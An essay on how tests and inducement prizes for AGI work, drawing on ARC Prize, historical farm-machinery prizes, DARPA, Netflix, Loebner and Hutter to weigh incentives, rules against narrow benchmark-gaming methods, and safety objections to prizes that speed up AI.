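In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified the claim, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. The requirement took the decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, but the published terms did not give the panel a test to apply. Its members would have to choose among definitions of AGI, with billions of dollars depending on their decision.

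A test used in a contract has to produce a yes or a no on a particular date, even in a borderline case. Researchers can instead publish a profile of ten abilities, report that a system is strong in eight, and leave readers to argue about what to call it. The parties to a contract also have to agree on who decides, how the deciders get access to a system that the developer may want to keep secret, and what happens if one side disputes the result. They can't replace the test whenever a better one appears, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, unless both agree. And they have to expect that either side might try to game the test, because one company may profit from an early declaration and the other from a late one.

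In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stopped tying their remaining payments to technological milestones. This removed much of the need for a test, because neither company now has to prove or disprove that AGI has arrived to know what it is owed.

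## What does a prize add to a test, and what does it distort?

The sponsor of an inducement prize hopes to get people to do work they would not otherwise do, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI tied money to AGI to divide the proceeds of work they were already doing. Most benchmarks pay nothing, so adding prize money is worthwhile only if it changes who enters, what they build or what they publish.

### What the money does

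A sponsor who gives a research grant chooses a team and pays it whether or not it succeeds. With a prize, the sponsor sets a condition and anyone can try, but the teams that fail bear their own costs. If 40 teams each spend $50,000 competing for a hypothetical $700,000 prize, the sponsor gets $2 million of work for $700,000, or for nothing if no team meets the condition. But the teams may duplicate much of each other's work.

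A prize that pays only for success needs a clear definition of success. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but had to wait until 1773 for part of the money because of a bitter dispute over the terms (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*).

Prize money also lets the sponsor set a deadline and impose rules that few people would accept for free. Under ARC Prize's 2026 rules, a team must publish its solution before it learns its official score on the private tasks, so it can't wait for a good result and then keep the method secret. In 2024 the team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but according to *ARC-AGI-2* it didn't publish its method and was ineligible. The top prize went to a team that scored 53.5%.

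A larger prize does not reliably bring more entrants. The first ARC contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The 2024 contest offered more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams, by ARC Prize's count. The number hardly changed in 2025, then rose to 8,466 in 2026. The prize that year was $2 million, but AI coding tools had also probably made it much easier to build an entry. The 2024 prize may have had more effect on companies, since the organisers knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to work on the puzzles.

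### A century of farm machinery

The best evidence on inducement prizes comes from shows that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Inventors competed for money and medals with machines such as ploughs and reapers. Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents.

The society usually announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines in use. They ran reapers on farms at harvest time and measured the force needed to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

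Simply counting patents in the fields with prizes would be misleading, because the society might have chosen fields where inventors were already making rapid progress. Brunt and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the years from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes between three groups of machines in an order it had fixed in 1855, so the prizes could not have been a response to the latest inventions. Patenting still rose in the fields with prizes, and the effects of money and gold medals were larger than over the whole century.

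Medals had more effect than money. On average, the cash covered only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, so it can't have paid for much development, but a winner could advertise the society's approval. Publicity may also matter more than money in AI prizes. The ARC winners in 2025 were two NVIDIA researchers. The company had little use for $25,000, but it could announce that its staff had won an "Artificial General Intelligence Competition".

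This is better evidence than the usual stories about single prizes, but it has limits. Inventors patented only about a fifth of the entries, so patents give an incomplete picture. The largest effect in the study was for gold medals, but the society announced only 16 of them. Prizes may also have drawn inventors away from other useful work. According to the 2011 version of the paper, such switching could not explain the rise in invention, but according to the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), it can explain part of it.

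The society also had an easier job than the sponsor of an AGI prize, because cutting an English wheat field in a trial was very close to the work farmers wanted a reaper to do. A program that solves grid puzzles well may or may not be closer to general intelligence. The society's trials were still expensive, at about £2,000 a year in 1878, and the cost was a major reason it later held fewer of them.

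### Self-driving cars and film ratings

DARPA's Grand Challenge also used a fairly direct test. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, with Stanford University's in first place. Several engineers who had competed later worked on Google's self-driving cars.

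The Netflix Prize rewarded a better score on a fixed set of data. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. The team that won in 2009 had blended hundreds of models. Netflix used a few techniques from earlier in the contest but never adopted the complete winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

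Both sponsors got what they had promised to pay for, but the vehicles were closer to something people wanted to use. We can't tell from either contest how fast the work would have gone without a prize, because there was no comparable field without one.

### An entrant's calculation

Suppose a team is considering two ways to win a $700,000 prize, the same amount as the ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize. It could build a narrow program that exploits the test's format, or a general system with the ability the sponsor wants. The costs and chances in this example are invented.

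| | Narrow method | General method |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Chance of winning | 20% | 2% |
| Expected winnings | $140,000 | $14,000 |
| Expected gain | $90,000 | −$9,986,000 |

A team that cares only about money will build the narrow program. The sponsor might try to fix this with a larger purse, but that makes the problem worse. If the purse is P dollars, the expected gains are

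Narrow: 0.20P − 50,000

General: 0.02P − 10,000,000

The general method breaks even when the purse, P, is $500 million. At that size, the narrow method has an expected gain of $99.95 million. Each extra dollar in the purse adds 20 cents to the narrow method's expected gain and only 2 cents to the general method's, so no purse is large enough to give the general method the higher expected gain.

The sponsor has to change the chances of winning or the costs to change the team's choice. If better rules cut the narrow method's chance to 0.1%, it loses $49,300 on average and nobody will enter it for the money. But the general method still loses almost its entire cost, and it becomes the better bet only when the purse exceeds about $524 million. Good rules can therefore keep a sponsor from paying for a narrow method but still not be enough to get a general one built.

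A general method is much more attractive if somebody else has already paid for most of it. If a team can adapt a free language model for $100,000 and has a 25% chance of winning, its expected gain is $75,000. That figure leaves out publicity and later uses of the work, which the farm prizes suggest can matter more than the cash. A company that expects to sell its general system to millions of customers may well enter it for a prize too, but it didn't build the system for the prize money.

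### Rules that make narrow methods less attractive

**Private tasks** stop a team from storing the answers. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" puzzles that determine the standings during the contest and 120 private ones that decide the winner.

The second set also removes the benefit of lucky guesses. Faisal reports that contestants made 98,208 submissions in 2026. A team that tries many versions and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. If a program has a 50% chance of solving each of 120 puzzles, its score will typically vary by about 4.6 percentage points. The best of 100 independent runs would score about 11 points above the program's average, but that advantage should disappear on new puzzles.

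New kinds of task, such as the unfamiliar mechanics in ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, protect better against programs written for the format, but they have to be tested on people first. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and paid $115 for each 90-minute session, or at least $57,500 before bonuses.

**Breadth** makes narrow methods expensive. If a contest has ten unrelated kinds of task and each needs its own $50,000 program, the narrow method in the example costs $500,000. With the same 20% chance of winning, it now loses $360,000 on average.

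**Limits on computing power** keep a rich team from trying enormous numbers of solutions. *ARC-AGI 2025* argues that ARC would not be an interesting benchmark without an explicit efficiency goal, because anyone could spend $1 million on extra computing. The contest allowed four fairly modest graphics processors for 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that one open model, producing about 490 tokens a second, can write roughly 21 million tokens in that time. This comes to 62,000 tokens for each of about 340 test grids, enough for only one long attempt per grid.

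Such limits also reward skills that have little to do with general intelligence. Frieder trained a smaller model to speed up the main one by drafting its output, and adapted other software to save memory. This work is useful to anyone who wants to run a large model cheaply, but a higher contest score from it doesn't mean the model has become better at learning.

### The Loebner, Hutter and ARC prizes compared

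| | Loebner Prize | Hutter Prize | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for payment | Best entry each year; larger sums for passing a fuller test | Beat the compression record by at least 1% | Highest scores, good papers, or 100% for the ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize |
| Who judges | People who talk to the programs | A computer checks the file and its size | A computer checks answers or counts moves; experts judge papers |
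| Resources allowed | Varied; conversations lasted 5 to more than 20 minutes | One processor core, under 10 GB of memory, about 50 hours | No internet; four graphics processors for 12 hours on the puzzles, one for nine hours on the games |
| Must winners publish their methods? | Not for the annual prize | Yes, since 2017 | Yes |
| Contribution to wider AI research | No visible influence on the models that later passed Turing tests | Better compressors, but little that language models use | Public methods for adapting to a new puzzle, and small models that reason cheaply |

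The Loebner contest always paid somebody, but the Royal Agricultural Society's judges refused to pay anyone in 1877. ARC Prize has combined the two approaches. It reserves the ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize for a perfect score, but its terms for the last ARC-AGI-2 contest guaranteed $500,000 to the leading entries whatever they scored.

The Hutter Prize pays for every measurable improvement, so contestants can win money without a breakthrough. Bowery (2005) had suggested a similar scheme in *The C-Prize*, which he posted to an internet newsgroup to ask for weaknesses in the rules. The discussion revealed that if contestants knew a future copy of Wikipedia would be the test file, they could add random-looking text to its articles, generated by a short program known only to them. Their compressors could then store the program instead of the text. Bowery avoided this by downloading a copy immediately.

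His proposal also handled the payments better in one respect. The Hutter Prize uses the same €500,000 in its formula every time. A contestant who halves the record in one step earns €250,000, but one who releases the same improvement in 69 steps of 1% could earn 69 × €5,000, or €345,000. Under Bowery's rule, each payment comes out of whatever is left in the fund. If Z is the initial fund and the record falls from L to S, the payments add up to

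Z × (1 − S/L)

however many steps the contestant takes, as long as nobody adds money. The incentive to release improvements slowly disappears. In practice, the Hutter Prize's publication rule gives contestants a reason not to wait, because a rival can study the published code and make the next improvement first.

Publication seems to have worked well for ARC. ARC Prize describes NVARC's winning entry in 2025 as an improved version of the 2024 winning method, combined with parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 prize for papers. In 2026 Case and Danger combined NVARC's published system with their own program, which has no neural network, and reached 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24%.

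Copying winners can also narrow the range of ideas. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the vast majority of participants used neural networks after the contest restarted in 2024. ARC Prize reported that in the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone contest, the second- and third-placed entries started from the same official template, used the same open model and worked in much the same way. The third-placed entry had extra components for comparing possible moves, but they were all turned off in its best run.

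### Prize entrants and unpaid laboratories

Commercial laboratories made the larger gains on all three ARC tests, although they could not win the prize money. ARC Prize runs an open leaderboard, separate from the contest, that allows internet access and much more computing power. On ARC-AGI-1, the best contest entry reached 55.5% in November 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% a month later. The Decoder called ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated in March 2026, months before any contest entry passed 85% on the private puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September with an adapter, while the contest winner finished the year with 72.56%.

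The contest entries ran under much tighter limits. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817. At an assumed $2 an hour to rent a suitable graphics processor, nine hours cost $18, roughly a thousandth as much. The hidden tasks also differed, so the scores do not measure exactly the same thing.

The laboratories pulled ahead of the prize entries when OpenAI trained a model to reason at length. Extra computing alone doesn't explain their lead. During the 2024 contest, entries on the open leaderboard could use about 1,000 times as much computing as the prize entries, yet the two groups' scores stayed close.

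Entrants have since benefited from the laboratories' work. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, had used an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba in its mid-season entry. It attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to process images. As in the $100,000 example, the team spent its effort adapting a general model that another company had paid to develop.

This makes the contest a poor measure of how far AI has come. Anyone who looked only at its results in November 2024 would have seriously underestimated what a laboratory was about to do. The open leaderboard was more informative, and laboratories did not need prize money to take part because they got publicity. Testing could also cost far more than most of the prizes. By ARC Prize's figures, running GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of effort with both harnesses cost about $358,500, roughly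 half the Grand Prize.

The prize worked better as an incentive. It paid outsiders to find cheap methods and publish them, which the laboratories had less reason to do. In 2026 a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. Nobody can tell how much of this work would have happened without a prize, but a company selling access to large models would probably not have made it a priority.

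### Paying for ideas and for tests

A sponsor can also pay for an explanation instead of a score. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* rewards ideas about how to do well on ARC. Entries must include working code, but the code doesn't need to score highly. In 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model won $50,000, twice what NVARC received for the highest score, with a score of about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. This addresses Shieber's complaint about the Loebner Prize, because a promising method can win while it still scores lower than a well-tuned trick. The drawback is that experts have to decide which ideas are promising.

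Prizes for writing tests, such as Google DeepMind's contest on Kaggle, pay entrants for exposing weaknesses, so entrants want models to score low, whereas someone trying to pass a test looks for the easiest way to score high. The easiest way to get low scores may be to write a bad question. For example, a contestant could submit a clock photo so blurred that nobody can tell the time, and every model would fail. Organisers can catch this by having people answer the questions first. Checking that a question reveals a weakness that matters is harder, because someone has to find out whether models that fail it also fail at useful work.

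Sponsors could use the same idea to protect their own tests by paying people, before a contest opens, to get high scores with programs that obviously lack the intended ability. Bowery got this kind of help free from a newsgroup, but a small payment might attract people with more time and skill. Sponsors could then fix the weaknesses before offering $700,000 that somebody could win by exploiting them.

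### The safety objection

Some arguments for slowing dangerous technology may also count against offering a prize for AGI, though they aren't specifically about prizes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that society should try to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. Yudkowsky goes further and has called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. If a prize for AGI brings a dangerous machine closer, it does the opposite of what both men want.

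One of the ARC Prize organisers' goals for 2026 is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI". When Chollet and Knoop announced the prize in 2024, they wrote, "We should be trying to incentivize new ideas, not slow them down." They thought regulators wrongly believed AGI was imminent and were therefore considering obstacles to research. They also argued that open research would spread new ideas widely and put small companies on a more even footing with large ones.

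Part of that argument is weaker now because it relied on the claim that progress had stalled. Openness also carries a risk that the announcement didn't discuss. If a published method turns out to be dangerous, its authors can't take it back.

One reply to the objection is that the prize money is too small to matter. Chollet and Knoop estimate that in 2023 alone, $20 billion went into AI companies they did not consider general. The $2 million on offer in 2026 is about one ten-thousandth of that. The ARC results support this reply, since the largest advances came from laboratories that were not competing for the money. But a small prize can redirect larger sums, as it did when startups changed their plans in 2024. ARC Prize also says that its benchmark "catalyzed" several open methods for improving AI reasoning. Organisers who take credit for such advances can't also say that their prize has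 no effect on the pace of research. The prize has probably sped up AI a little, mostly by making methods cheaper and more widely available.

Another reply is that public tests give warning of advances in AI. ARC Prize describes its mission as guiding "researchers, industry, and regulators" with lasting benchmarks, and all of them could see the jump on ARC-AGI-3 from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months. This warning is useful, although it came only after OpenAI had built the model. It also justifies the leaderboard more than the prize money, because laboratories submit models to the leaderboard without being paid.

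The effect on safety also depends on which methods a prize encourages. Case and Danger argue that programs like theirs could improve AI security because people can read every step of the reasoning. A prize that pays only for the score doesn't reward this readability, so a sponsor who values it would have to make it a condition of payment. A sponsor more worried about how fast AI advances could keep the hidden tasks and the leaderboard but pay only the people who write and check the tests. Developers could still use those tests to improve their models, but the sponsor would no longer be paying them to do so.
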